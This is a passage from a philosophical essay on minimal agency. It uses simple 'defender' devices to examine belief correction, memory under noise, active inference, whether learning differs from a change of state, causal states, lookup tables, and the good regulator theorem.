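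The origin of the goals can't be the whole difference, since, according to the entry, natural selection built the goal of survival into living things. What the goal is about may matter more. An organism regulates itself to keep existing, while a thermostat regulates a room. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, develop such an account, in which the norms that make error possible come from a system's self-maintenance. A thermostat that lets the room freeze has failed to do what its owner wanted, but on this account nothing has gone wrong for the thermostat itself.

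In the changing invasion game, goal correction alone does not help. Suppose a defender notices its slips at once and has time for a second attempt, which also goes wrong one time in ten. It then reaches the door it aims for with probability 0.99. But a defender without memory aims for the wrong door half the time, so it still blocks only half the attacks. To do better, it has to correct its guess about the rule.

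### Switching after a failure

A defender with one bit of memory can do this very simply by keeping its guess about the rule after a block and switching after a failure. (It is a close relative of the improved hard-wired defender, which Räz refuses to call an agent.)

If the guess is right, the defender blocks with probability 0.9 and keeps it. If the guess is wrong, the defender fails with probability 0.9 and switches to the right one. So whatever it guessed, its new guess fits the round it has just played with probability 0.9. That guess will be right in the next round if it is correct and the rule stays the same, or if it is wrong and the rule flips:

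$$0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.05=0.86.$$

It therefore blocks 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.86 = 0.788 of the attacks.

A defender with four internal states can do better by holding each guess either confidently or tentatively. A block makes it confident. After a failure, a confident defender keeps its guess but becomes tentative, while a tentative one switches to the other guess and stays tentative. A confident guess therefore changes only after two failures in a row.

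Let $a$ and $b$ be the long-run probabilities that the defender is right and, respectively, confident or tentative. Let $c$ be the probability that it is wrong and tentative, and $d$ that it is wrong and confident. In the long run, these probabilities must be the same after a round as before it:

$$\begin{aligned}
a&=0.95\,(0.9a+0.9b)+0.05\,(0.1c+0.1d)\\
b&=0.95\,(0.1a+0.9c)+0.05\,(0.1b+0.9d)\\
c&=0.95\,(0.1b+0.9d)+0.05\,(0.1a+0.9c)\\
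d&=0.95\,(0.1c+0.1d)+0.05\,(0.9a+0.9b)
\end{aligned}$$

and $a+b+c+d=1$. With $g=a+b$ for the probability of a right guess, the first equation gives $a=0.005+0.85g$ and the last gives $d=0.095-0.05g$. Putting these into the second gives $0.883g=0.7835$, so $g\approx0.887$. The four probabilities are about 0.759, 0.128, 0.062 and 0.051. The defender guesses right in about 89% of rounds and blocks about 81% of attacks.

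The extra states help because a failure is stronger evidence of a wrong guess at some times than at others. The tentative defender's guess was wrong in 81% of its failures. The confident defender's guess was wrong in only 38% of its failures, and the other 62% were slips despite a right guess. The one-bit defender can't distinguish these situations. Its guess was wrong in 59% of all its failures, so the best it can do is switch after every failure.

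Waiting for a second failure is a disadvantage if the rule changes often:

| Probability that the rule flips | One-bit defender guesses right | Four-state defender guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 98.8% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 88.7% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 80.8% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 69.0% |

Neither defender stores a probability. An observer can calculate that the four-state defender's guess is right 94% of the time when it is confident and 67% when it is tentative. If the rule flipped in a fifth of all rounds, these figures would be 77% and 54%, even though the defender itself would be the same. The percentages therefore depend on both the defender and its environment. Storing exact probabilities would improve the defender's accuracy very little. A defender that used Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each rule after every round would guess right in about 88.8% of rounds.

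### When the right answer keeps moving

Vidal and Durfee (2018), in *Predicting the Expected Behavior of Agents that Learn About Agents*, give a general equation for the error of a learner in this position. They wrote it for groups of agents in which one agent's learning can change what the others ought to do. It uses four rates:

- the *volatility* $v$ is the probability that the right action changes from one round to the next;
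- the *retention rate* $r$ is the probability that a learner keeps a correct choice;
- the *learning rate* $l$ is the probability that it replaces a wrong choice with the correct one;
- the *change rate* $c$ is the probability that it replaces a wrong choice with anything else, correct or not.

If there are $n$ possible actions and the present probability of error is $e_t$, the expected error in the next round is

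$$e_{t+1}=1-r+v\,\frac{nr-1}{n-1}+e_t\left(r-l+v\,\frac{n(l-r)+l-c}{n-1}\right).$$

With two actions, any change to a wrong choice makes it right, so $c=l$ and the equation becomes

$$e_{t+1}=1-r+v(2r-1)+(r-l)(1-2v)\,e_t.$$

For the one-bit defender, $r=l=0.9$, so the last term vanishes and the error is 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.14 from the second round on, whatever the initial error. The four-state defender has an average retention rate of about 0.986 and an average learning rate of about 0.496. It takes longer to give up a wrong guess but rarely abandons a right one. Its long-run error is 0.113, whether calculated from the equation or from the stationary probabilities. But the equation can't be used to calculate its error round by round, because it treats the rates as constants, and this defender's rates depend on how often it is confident.

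Vidal and Durfee also tested their framework on a simulated market in which two sellers could each choose among 20 prices. The predicted errors resembled the observed ones, but Vidal and Durfee had tuned the learning and change rates by experiment. The observed error took longer to start falling than predicted, which they attribute to the sellers' early random exploration.

The simplified equation assumes that changes in the right answer don't depend on whether the learner is currently right. This assumption fails in a game where two agents each want to choose the same action as the other, and after every round each adopts the action that would have been right. If they start with different actions, they swap them after every round, so neither ever succeeds even though both correct every error.

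To succeed in the long run in the changing invasion game, a system must use the results, because only they carry information about the rule. But it can use them without correcting its beliefs after failures. The damped learner, for example, strengthens connections only after successes.

### Keeping what is stored

Both defenders need their memory to stay unchanged between rounds, but no physical memory is perfectly reliable. A basic fact about Markov chains limits how long a finite memory can last under noise. Suppose a finite chain is *irreducible*, meaning that it can get from every state to every other, and *aperiodic*, meaning that its possible return times to a state have no common divisor greater than 1. Over time, the probability of being in each state then approaches a value that doesn't depend on where the chain started.

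For some number of steps $m$, the chain can get from any state to any state in exactly $m$ steps with probability at least $\delta>0$. If two independent copies start in different states, then in every stretch of $m$ steps they have a chance of at least $\delta^2$ of ending up in one particular state together. Once they meet, they have the same future probabilities because they follow the same transition table. The chance that they haven't met after $k$ stretches is at most $(1-\delta^2)^k$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows, so the influence of the starting state also goes to zero.

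This result does not apply to a bit that never flips, because the chain can never get from 0 to 1. But if a stored bit flips with probability 0.01 per step, its first flip comes after 100 steps on average. The probability that it has its original value after $t$ steps is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot0.98^t$, which is 0.57 after 100 steps.

Redundancy can slow the forgetting. Suppose the system stores three copies, which flip independently, and after each step it sets all three to the majority value. If the vote itself never goes wrong, the stored value changes only when at least two copies flip in the same step. This has a probability of

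$$3\times0.01^2\times0.99+0.01^3=0.000298,$$

so the value lasts about 3,360 steps on average. Copies without regular repair help much less:

| Storage | Probability that the value is wrong after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One bit | 0.434 |
| Three copies, with a vote only at the end | 0.401 |
| Three copies, with an error-free vote after every step | 0.029 |
| Five copies, with an error-free vote after every step | 0.001 |

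If the vote is noisy, how long the stored value lasts depends on whether the copies share one vote or each have their own. If a single vote resets all the copies and comes out wrong with probability 0.01, the value lasts only about 97 steps, slightly less than in an unprotected bit. Extra copies can't raise this above about 100, because one bad vote corrupts them all. If each of the three copies has its own vote, and the votes go wrong independently, a single bad vote damages only one copy, and the next round of voting usually repairs it. The value then lasts about 860 steps. In all these cases, noise can still take the memory from any state to any other, so the value is eventually lost.

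Protecting the stored bit from noise makes little difference to the one-bit defender. If its bit also flipped with probability 0.01 a round, its share of right guesses would fall only from 86% to 85.3%, because the rule makes its guesses out of date five times as fast as the noise corrupts them. Protection matters far more to a defender that has learned the meaning of constant signs and then gets no further results. After 100 rounds, the probability that it still has the right meaning is 0.57 if it stored a single bit and 0.97 if it stored three copies with an error-free vote.

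Protecting memory from errors is not enough to make a system an agent, because a majority vote among stored copies preserves a false belief just as well as a true one. Such protection is at most a precondition, and only for systems that depend on stored information, which a simple thermostat does not have. But if agents must learn, what they learn has to last long enough to affect what they do.

### One principle for prediction and correction

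Active inference, a theory that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work, derives both prediction and correction from a single principle. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) explains that an organism has to stay within a limited range of states, as a fish has to stay in water. States outside that range are improbable for that kind of organism and in this technical sense "surprising". An organism can't compute the surprise directly, but it can keep down a quantity called free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise. It can do this by changing its internal state to fit its percepts, which is a form of belief correction, or by acting so that its percepts fit what it expects, which is a form of goal correction.

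Accurate prediction alone would give a defender no reason to block anything. A defender that knew the rule and deliberately went to the wrong door would let attackers through nine times in ten, and it could predict its failures as accurately as a good defender predicts its blocks. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, therefore give an agent two models. A prediction model represents what would follow from each course of action, and a preference model represents what the agent would like to happen. After history $h$, the expected free energy of a course of action $a$ is

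$$G(a)=D\big(P(s\mid a,h)\,\|\,P(s\mid h)\big)+\mathbb E\big[H(o\mid s,h)\big].$$

The first term, the *risk*, measures how far the predicted external states $s$ are from the preferred ones, using the same $D$ that Little and Sommer use for missing information. The second, the *ambiguity*, is how uncertain the agent would still be, on average, about the observations $o$ if it knew the external states. The agent is more likely to take a course of action if its expected free energy is lower.

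For the defender that thinks the straight rule is 80% likely, let $s$ be whether it blocks the next attack. It sees the result without error, so there is no ambiguity. If its preference model gives a block a probability of 0.9, going with the arrow has a risk of 0.15 bits and going against it has a risk of 1.67 bits. But a move that was certain to block would also have a risk of 0.15 bits, because its probability of blocking would exceed the preferred 0.9. A defender that wants to block as often as possible therefore needs a preferred probability very close to 1. If it maximised expected utility instead, a more certain block would always be better.

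Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, separate beliefs from preferences because they think intentional action depends on both. They hold that an agent acts to reduce the discrepancy between the outcomes it predicts and those it prefers. They illustrate the role of information with a small T-shaped maze that has cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. Each arm is equally likely to have the cheese, and entering either one traps the agent. A cue elsewhere shows which arm has the cheese. The agent plans only one step ahead, but it visits the cue first because the one bit of information it gains there counts as valuable in itself. A defender in the three-round invasion game that valued information in this way would also have a reason to inspect the rule without planning all three rounds. Valuing information has no effect in the ordinary changing game, because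 the defender learns the same amount about the rule from either move.

Da Costa and colleagues say that any reward-learning method that meets their assumptions can in theory be rewritten as active inference, with suitable prediction and preference models. This makes the framework useful for comparing agents but weaker as a test of agency. If a simple switching defender also fits the description, that doesn't show that it has separate beliefs and preferences.

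### Could a system live on reducing error?

Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, argues that the free energy principle confuses staying stable with staying alive. When someone pushes a pendulum, it too returns to the state in which it is most likely to be found, which is rest. The cybernetician Ross Ashby accepted that pendulums and organisms differ only in the complexity of their mechanisms. Nave's main comparison is with a more impressive machine, the control centre of Britain's electricity grid. The centre forecasts demand and calls up reserves to hold the grid at 400 kilovolts. It also depends on the electricity it regulates, since its backup generators could run for only a limited time in a blackout.

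If the power did run out, the control centre's wires and transistors would stay intact, and it could start again once the supply returned. A bacterium's membrane and enzymes, by contrast, fall apart unless its own metabolism keeps rebuilding them. It must find the energy and matter to do this or cease to exist. Nave thinks only systems that rebuild themselves in this way have their own existence as a goal, and that keeping a variable steady is not enough, however good the predictions behind it. The Markov chains for the defenders omit this problem because a transition table never wears out.

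Kiverstein and colleagues accept that pendulums fit the mathematics of active inference. Two pendulums on the same beam can come to swing in step, and one can describe each as inferring the other's motion. They call this "mere" active inference, because a pendulum can't choose to change its relation to its surroundings. In "adaptive" active inference, a system compares possible sequences of actions and selects those with the lowest expected free energy. Their example is a simulated bacterium by Tschantz and colleagues, which learns when to swim straight and when to tumble in search of a better direction.

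The distinction deals with the pendulum but not with the control centre. An automated centre that compared different schedules for its reserves could meet the definition of adaptive active inference, and its wires would still survive a blackout. Kiverstein and colleagues also reply more directly that the theory could represent self-production itself. They suggest drawing a statistical boundary around each process in a living system and modelling how the activity of one process keeps another within the states it needs. They only sketch this approach and leave the formal models to later work. They also leave open whether a simulated organism, which has no body to maintain, could be autonomous or only a model of something autonomous.

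Di Paolo and colleagues also object that a system that keeps returning to the same range of states soon forgets its past, whereas an organism's past shapes how it develops and learns. But every irreducible, aperiodic finite chain forgets eventually, and an organism needs its memories only while it lives, so long-run forgetting does not by itself set organisms apart. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that a system that balances exploration against the pursuit of its goals never settles in one state for good, and that its history can affect it along the way. Di Paolo and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that metamorphosis and learning new skills change the range of states open to an organism. A finite chain can represent such changes only if the modeller lists all the later states in advance.

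Aguilera and colleagues studied simple linear systems and found that the principle applies only if the system and its environment influence each other symmetrically. This is a problem because an agent is supposed to be able to regulate the exchange from its own side. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the models are idealisations, and that real systems can depart from them for a time while fitting them on average. This defends the models as approximations, but if a system can fit a model on average while departing from it in the respect that makes the system an agent, a good fit is weak evidence of agency.

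## Whether learning is more than a change of state

The defenders that corrected their guesses did so by moving between two or four internal states under fixed rules. The projective simulation learner's weights are also part of its state, so if they can take only finitely many values, one can write the whole learner as a fixed transition table. The learner seems different from the defenders because its policy changes with its weights. Räz relies on this difference when he argues that only learning, and not mere history-dependence, gives a system control.

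### A learner with 81 memory states

Suppose each weight is 1, 2 or 3. A reward adds 1 to the weight of the connection the defender has just used, unless that weight is already 3, and weights never decrease. The defender has two weights for each of the two arrows, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 memory states for one arrow and 9 × 9 = 81 for both.

In the game with a single inversion and no slips, the defender passes through only a few of these states. The pair (3, 1) means that the defender's weights when it sees a right arrow are 3 for going right and 1 for going left. Its responses to a right arrow develop as follows.

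| Where the attacker goes after a right arrow | Weights (right, left) | Probability of a block | Weights after a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (before the inversion) | (1, 1) | 1/2 | (2, 1) |
| Right | (2, 1) | 2/3 | (3, 1) |
| Right | (3, 1) | 3/4 | (3, 1) |
| Left (after the inversion) | (3, 1) | 1/4 | (3, 2) |
| Left | (3, 2) | 2/5 | (3, 3) |
| Left | (3, 3) | 1/2 | (3, 3) |

A failure leaves the weights as they are. The defender needs 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 encounters with the arrow, on average, to reach its best performance. After the inversion it needs another 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 to reach (3, 3). Both weights are then at the cap, so no reward can change them, and from then on the defender in effect chooses at random with equal odds, even if the signs are turned back.

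Slips have the same effect even if the signs never change. A defender in state (3, 1) selects the wrong move a quarter of the time. If a tenth of those moves come out reversed, the reversed moves block the attacker, and the reward strengthens the wrong connection. The first such reward comes after 40 encounters on average and the second after another 25, so the defender falls from its best performance to chance in about 65 encounters.

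Forgetting would let the defender leave (3, 3) and adapt again. For example, each weight above 1 could drop by 1 with some small probability after every round. But adding this rule only changes the numbers in the transition table. In the changing invasion game, the environment has four states, so the joint chain has 4 × 81 = 324 states and its table has 104,976 entries, most of them zero. These entries stay fixed while the defender learns, and its learning consists of moves between states.

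A higher cap on the weights makes the table larger, but the table is still fixed. With weights up to 1,000, there would be 10¹² memory states. *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex* (Kechrimparis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) includes a fixed table of this kind in its definition of an adaptive agent. The agent's policy is a single rule that takes the present input and memory state and gives both an action and the next memory state, so anything that adapts is in the memory.

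### One device, two descriptions

Räz requires the output function itself to change, not just a fixed function that takes past percepts as extra input, but the two are hard to distinguish. If a defender is history-dependent, there are two histories ending in the same arrow that give different probabilities for its next move. Just before that arrow appeared, the defender was already disposed to respond to it differently in the two cases because of what had happened earlier, so its way of turning arrows into moves had changed with experience. As with the one-bit defender, any history-dependent device has a changing output function if we leave its memory out of the function's input, and a fixed one if we include it.

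*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formally separates policy from learning by dividing an agent into a fixed scheme that sorts histories into states, a policy that assigns action probabilities to those states, and a learning rule that selects a policy based on the history. For the capped learner, the natural choice is to sort histories by the latest arrow, in which case the learning rule selects a new policy after each reward. But histories can also be sorted by the latest arrow and the weights together. This gives 2 × 81 = 162 states and a single policy that covers them all, so the learning rule always selects the same policy.

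Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, show how general this ambiguity is. They define an agent as a function from histories to action probabilities, and treat agents and policies as essentially the same. One then picks a set of simpler agents, called a basis, and describes the agent as switching between them in response to experience. They treat this switching as the behavioural sign of learning, and call an agent a continual learner if it never settles on one member of the basis. They prove that every agent can be described as switching between the members of a basis, for infinitely many bases that don't contain it.

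Even the hard-wired defender counts as learning under some bases. If the basis is "always go left" and "always go right", the defender switches whenever the arrow changes and never settles, so it counts as learning forever. If the basis is "follow the arrow" and "go against the arrow", the defender is itself a member and never switches, so it does not count as learning. Abel and colleagues accept that an agent's behaviour has many plausible interpretations, and say only that one can understand it *as if* it were searching. This dependence on the basis is fine for engineers, who usually have one in mind, such as all the possible weights of a particular neural network. It is more awkward for a theory of agency, because if agency requires learning, and learning depends on the basis, then whether something is an agent seems to depend on how we choose to describe it.

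Räz needs a reason to prefer the description in which the projective simulation defender learns and the improved hard-wired defender does not. He might appeal to how fast things change, how compactly the device stores its experience, or where its settings came from.

### Fast and slow changes

Briegel and De las Cuevas describe learning in simple animals as the slow shaping of a fast reflex circuit. Percepts and moves would then belong to the fast process, and any slow change would count as learning. They add that this separation is possible only for simple agents and can't explain more complex behaviour.

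In the changing invasion game, the arrow differs from the previous one in half of all rounds. The one-bit defender changes its guess about once in 5 rounds and the four-state defender about once in 15, so by this standard the four-state defender is more clearly a learner. However, the improved hard-wired defender meets the standard even more easily. In the game with one inversion, it changes its response to each arrow at most twice, whereas an uncapped learner's weights change with every block, so Räz would have to count the hard-wired defender as the better example of learning.

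The speed of a change is also a poor guide to whether a person has learned. Someone who hears that the signs have just been inverted will change her response at once, and she has plainly learned something.

### Causal states and compactness

Räz describes the improved hard-wired defender as "nothing more than a database" with an output for every possible history. This suggests that a learner, unlike a database, condenses its experience. To test this, we need to know how much memory a device's behaviour requires, regardless of how the device is built.

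*Causal states* answer this question. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for all later actions, whatever percepts may follow. Merging all such histories leaves the smallest set of states that is enough to predict the device's behaviour. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, use causal states to define a *canonical agent model*. It consists of the causal states and a table that gives, for each causal state and percept, the probability of each action and the causal state that follows. The model is unique, and no other model that predicts equally well and always fixes the next state from the present state, percept and action has fewer states. (Their formal treatment assumes a process with constant statistics and no first round. A defender that starts with blank weights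 doesn't fit this assumption, but one can merge its finite histories in the same way.)

For the defenders described so far, this gives:

| Defender | Causal states |
|---|---|
| Hard-wired | 1 |
| Moves as the previous arrow pointed | 2 |
| One bit of memory | 2 |
| Improved hard-wired | 4 |
| Confident or tentative guesses | 4 |
| Learner with weights capped at 3 | 81 |

No two of the capped learner's 81 states can be merged. For example, with weights of (1, 1), (2, 2) or (3, 3) it is equally likely to go either way, but after one reward for going right, its probability of going right is 2/3, 3/5 or 1/2 respectively. The improved hard-wired defender only needs to store one move for each arrow, which takes two bits, so it is not a database of histories and is far more compact than the learner.

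One can also measure how much of its memory a device uses in the long run. Kechrimparis and colleagues use the *statistical complexity*,

$$C=-\sum_i \pi_i\log_2\pi_i,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the long-run probability of causal state $i$, given some stream of inputs. Their example is an agent that watches a coin and has to announce whether each toss matches the one two steps earlier. It has to remember the last two tosses, so for a fair coin it needs 2 bits. In the changing invasion game the one-bit defender needs 1 bit and the defender with confident and tentative guesses about 1.7 bits. The capped learner without forgetting needs none, because all its weights eventually reach 3 and stay there.

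Kechrimparis and colleagues also show that one strategy may need more memory than another in a classical device but less in a quantum device. So compactness is a useful measure of how demanding a strategy is, but it doesn't separate the devices that Räz calls learners from the others.

### A trained table and its copy

That leaves the origin of the settings. Suppose an engineer trains a capped defender in the constant game until it follows each arrow three quarters of the time. She then builds a second device, types in the same four weights and gives it the same update rule. Both devices are in the same causal state of the same canonical agent model. They respond with the same probabilities to every possible sequence of percepts, so no later test could show which was trained.

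If she leaves out the update rule, the frozen copy follows each arrow three quarters of the time whatever happens, so it has only one causal state. Reinforcement learning often produces something similar in practice. *Position* (2026) describes an agent that searches for a policy, stops learning, and is then put into use with that policy fixed.

As long as the signs stay constant and there are no slips, the frozen copy and the trained defender behave alike, because the trained defender's weights can't rise any further. They behave differently only if the signs change. Baltieri and colleagues capture this with a second kind of model, the *support-restricted* agent model, which covers only the percepts that can occur when the agent is paired with a given environment and treats any others as failed queries. In the constant game, the two devices have the same restricted model from the end of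 training onwards, but their unrestricted models differ. The ability to go on learning is therefore a real feature of the trained defender's present organisation, even if its environment never triggers it.

### Does the origin matter?

Räz, like Fischer and Ravizza, holds a historical view of ownership, on which the trained defender is a candidate agent and the unfrozen copy is merely a product of its designer. Some ordinary properties depend on history. A perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery because someone other than the bank printed it. Origins also matter when we assign responsibility. If the unfrozen copy lets attackers through, we can reasonably ask the engineer why she chose those weights.

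The alternative view is that only present organisation matters to agency. A copied key is a working key because it opens the door, just as the original does. In a Markov chain there is a strong argument for this view. The future depends on the past only through the present state, so a difference in origin alone can't explain anything the two defenders do after the copying. We could add a label to each defender's state to record whether its weights were learned or typed in, but the label would never affect a move, so it would disappear when we merged histories into causal states.

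The historical view also has some odd consequences. In the constant game, the copy could block attackers for thousands of rounds without changing any weights, because the relevant weights are already at the cap. If ownership requires a device to acquire its settings through its own experience, the copy would never become an agent, even with as much experience as any trained defender. If the signs were then inverted, one success would change one weight, and it is unclear whether the copy would own its whole mechanism or only that part. And if the engineer picked one of the 81 memory states at random, she would have a 1 in 81 chance of getting the trained state by luck.

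Räz could accept all of this, but his thesis would then be about a system's history, and no experiment on the finished devices could support or undermine it. Dependence on history seems appropriate for responsibility, but less so for the thin kind of agency he has in mind, which is supposed to apply to simple systems because of what they can do.

It is still useful to distinguish learning from other kinds of history-dependence. The one-bit defender and the defender that moves as the previous arrow pointed both have two causal states, but only the one-bit defender's memory carries information about something lasting in its environment. Its guess usually fits the current rule, whereas the previous arrow is useless for predicting the next attack. One could reserve "learning" for memory that comes to carry such information through experience and affects what the device does. Whether a device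 learns would then depend on its environment as well as the device itself, but not on its speed, its compactness or who built it. Räz would have to accept that the improved hard-wired defender also learns in this sense.

### A table of histories

If an agent's behaviour is just a function of its history, one could try to build a device that stores the whole function. The device would need no learning rule, only a record of what has happened so far and a list that gives a response for every possible record.

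In the invasion game, each completed round has eight possible combinations of arrow, move and result. In round $t$ the defender has $t-1$ completed rounds behind it and one of two arrows in front of it, so the list needs $2\cdot 8^{t-1}$ entries for that round alone. For a game of $T$ rounds the total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}2\cdot 8^{t-1}=\tfrac27\,(8^T-1).$$

| Rounds | Entries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
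| 2 | 18 |
| 5 | 9,362 |
| 10 | about 307 million |
| 20 | about 3.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 250 | about 1.7 × 10²²⁵ |

A list for 20 rounds would take up about 41,000 terabytes at one bit per entry, and the device would use only 20 of its entries in any one game. A defender that never chooses at random could leave its own moves out of the record, but the list would still grow fourfold with every round. The one-bit defender matches the behaviour of one of these lists by following the arrow when the number of failures so far is even and going against it when the number is odd.

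*Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026) makes the same point about systems that handle language. If a table stores a separate answer for every input up to some length, its size is the number of inputs multiplied by the average length of an answer. The number of inputs can grow combinatorially with the permitted length, while the amount of useful output over a fixed period does not. According to the paper, lookup tables are still possible for inputs of limited length, but they become enormous relative to their useful output.

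Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, seems to find a deeper difference. He discusses consciousness rather than agency, and considers whether a system can be replaced by another that gives the same outputs. A lookup table can replace any system with a fixed input-output function, but Hoel argues that a static table can't replace a system that keeps learning, because the same input may later require a different output. This is correct if the input is only the latest percept. A table that also receives the history can reproduce the learner's responses for as many rounds as it covers, although it is then no longer static in Hoel's sense. His contrast therefore depends on what counts as input, as did the contrast between a fixed and a changing output function.

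Adlam and colleagues consider lookup tables as an objection to their claim that agents need world models. They reply that a table would be infeasible in a complex environment because it would need an entry for every variation in the weather, the buses and the agent's goals. They add that a table handles unfamiliar inputs badly because it can only interpolate between stored cases. This second reply applies only to incomplete tables, since a complete one has no unfamiliar inputs. Adlam and colleagues concede that, for non-quantum systems, the difference between looking up similar cases and modelling is one of degree.

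The argument from size therefore shows only that learning is practically necessary, not that it is conceptually necessary. For a game of any fixed length, a table that behaves exactly like a learner is logically possible, and being too large to build would not disqualify it as an agent. Räz calls learning a "practical necessity" when he discusses large mazes, but his thesis about agency requires learning to be conceptually necessary. An endless game does make a finite list of all histories logically impossible. But it only follows that a finite device must treat some histories alike, which the improved hard-wired defender also does.

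### When a model is worth having

Large tables are impossible, so an agent needs some form of compression instead. A world model is only one form, so the impossibility of large tables doesn't by itself show that agents need one. Adlam and colleagues argue that a system which chooses well across many circumstances must already contain something that predicts the outcome of each action. The one-bit defender is a small-scale counterexample. It replaces an astronomically long list with a simple rule about failures, and nothing in it predicts the result of a move.

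How well stored cases carry over to new ones depends on the environment. Suppose the attacker's sign consists of ten lamps, each on or off, and a defender has stored the correct response to all but one of the 1,024 patterns. It responds to the missing pattern as it would to the most similar stored patterns, the ten that differ from it by one lamp. If only the first lamp matters, nine of these ten have the same correct response as the missing pattern. If the attacker goes right when the number of lit lamps is even and left when it is odd, none of them do, so the defender gets the missing pattern wrong despite having stored all the others. A defender that counted the lit lamps could still respond correctly, without a model of what its moves do.

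A model becomes worthwhile when the same facts serve many goals. In the maze with 46 positions, a device with one fixed goal needs a table of 45 moves, one for each other position. A model that records where each of the four moves leads from each position needs 46 × 4 = 184 entries, so the table is smaller for a single goal. But the table grows to 225 entries with five possible goals, and to 2,070 if every position can be the goal, while the model stays the same size. The model is also easier to update. A new wall in one cell affects at most eight of the model's entries (the four moves out of that cell and up to four into it), but it can change many entries in the table because it can alter the best route from many positions to many goals.

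Modelling uses less memory than storing responses but takes more time, because the device has to work out a route whenever it gets a new goal. Stored responses may be better if the goal never changes or the device must respond at once. Modelling is most useful when goals or obstacles change often, past responses transfer poorly, and the device has enough time to calculate.

Even then, the agent may not need to model everything its environment could do. Baltieri and colleagues describe an environment with a hidden bit that the agent can only read noisily. One action replaces the bit with a fresh coin toss and the other leaves it alone. An agent could keep accumulating evidence by leaving the bit alone, so a model that covers all possible sequences of actions needs infinitely many causal states. They pair this environment with a controller that has three memory states and never leaves the bit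 alone more than twice in a row. A model of that pairing needs only five states, plus one for actions the controller would never take.

The changing invasion game also has infinitely many causal states on the environment's side, because each further round that fits the straight rule makes it more probable that the next round will be straight. The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.86, 0.934 and so on towards a limit of about 0.944, which it never reaches. A perfect predictor would have to distinguish all these cases, but the four-state defender guesses the rule almost as well without doing so.

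## Whether success at a task proves that a model is inside

The four-state defender does well without a world model. This seems to conflict with a famous claim from cybernetics that a system must be a model of anything it controls well. If the claim is true, anything that succeeds at a control task meets the condition that an agent must model its environment.

### The good regulator theorem

The claim comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). One of its examples is a hunter who shoots at a passing pheasant. The disturbances $D$ include the wind, the light and the angle at which the bird appears. They affect the system $S$, which covers the bird, the gun and everything else outside the hunter's brain. The regulator $R$ is what happens in the brain. Together, $R$ and $S$ determine the outcome $Z$, and the good outcomes $G$ are the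 hits.

For the proof, Conant and Ashby set $G$ aside and call a regulator successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome,

$$H(Z)=-\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z),$$

as small as possible. Low entropy means that the outcome is easy to predict, and one can calculate it even for outcomes that have no numerical scale, such as the species of fish in a net. But a predictable outcome need not be a good one. As Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, points out, a regulator could also minimise the entropy by always forcing the same bad outcome.

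Suppose an attacker goes left with probability 0.4, goes right with probability 0.4 and otherwise stays away. The defender sees which of these the attacker does, and the defender's moves are never reversed.

| Attacker | Defender goes left | Defender goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left | kept out | gets in |
| Goes right | gets in | kept out |
| Stays away | kept out | kept out |

A defender that always matches the attacker's direction keeps every attacker out, so the entropy is zero. If the defender went the wrong way in a tenth of the attacks on the left, 4% of all attacks would succeed, and the entropy would be 0.24 bits.

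The proof generalises this comparison. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability from the response with the rarer outcome to the one with the more common outcome would lower the entropy, so the regulator isn't optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to a state only if the outcome is the same either way. Fixing one of those responses for each state gives an equally successful regulator whose response is a function $h$ of the system's state.

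In the example, a defender that tosses a coin when the attacker stays away is also optimal, but its move is not a function of the state. Conant and Ashby accept that such regulators are not models and call them "unnecessarily complex". The theorem is therefore weaker than the title of their paper, because it covers only the simplest optimal regulators, and "model" means only that the regulator's response is a function of the system's state.

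That function can discard almost all the information in its input. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest optimal regulator holds the putter at a fixed angle, such as 63 degrees. A constant angle is still a function of the hole's position, so by Conant and Ashby's standard the putter models that position. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator that merely copied its input would also count as a model. He adds that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the state. The defender in the table has this information, but a defender in the changing invasion game does not, because it never sees the rule.

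The function $h$ also links the present response only to the present state, so a regulator that follows it needn't predict anything or record the past. Conant and Ashby nevertheless concluded that the brain, if it is to regulate well, has to learn by forming models of its environment. They note that if the probabilities of the system's states change slowly, the best function may change with them. But the theorem doesn't show how a regulator would find the new function, and a designer could supply it.

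Conant and Ashby do have a separate argument for responding early. They consider it inferior to regulate by reacting to errors, because some errors always remain. For example, a cow's brain has a centre that makes the muscles and liver produce more heat when the blood cools, but the blood has to cool first. Nerves in the skin can sense cold air before that happens. The argument gives a good reason to sense the causes of errors, but a fixed reflex that links cold skin to extra heat would do that without a model of the weather.

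### When a regulator has to store a model

Wentworth repairs the theorem in two stages. He first lets the regulator have incomplete evidence about the state, and replaces the goal of low entropy with high expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator's response then depends only on the probability of each state given the evidence. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also lets the outcome be partly random, as it is for a defender whose moves are sometimes reversed. But the result only shows that the regulator behaves as if it first calculated these probabilities. It might produce the same response without calculating them.

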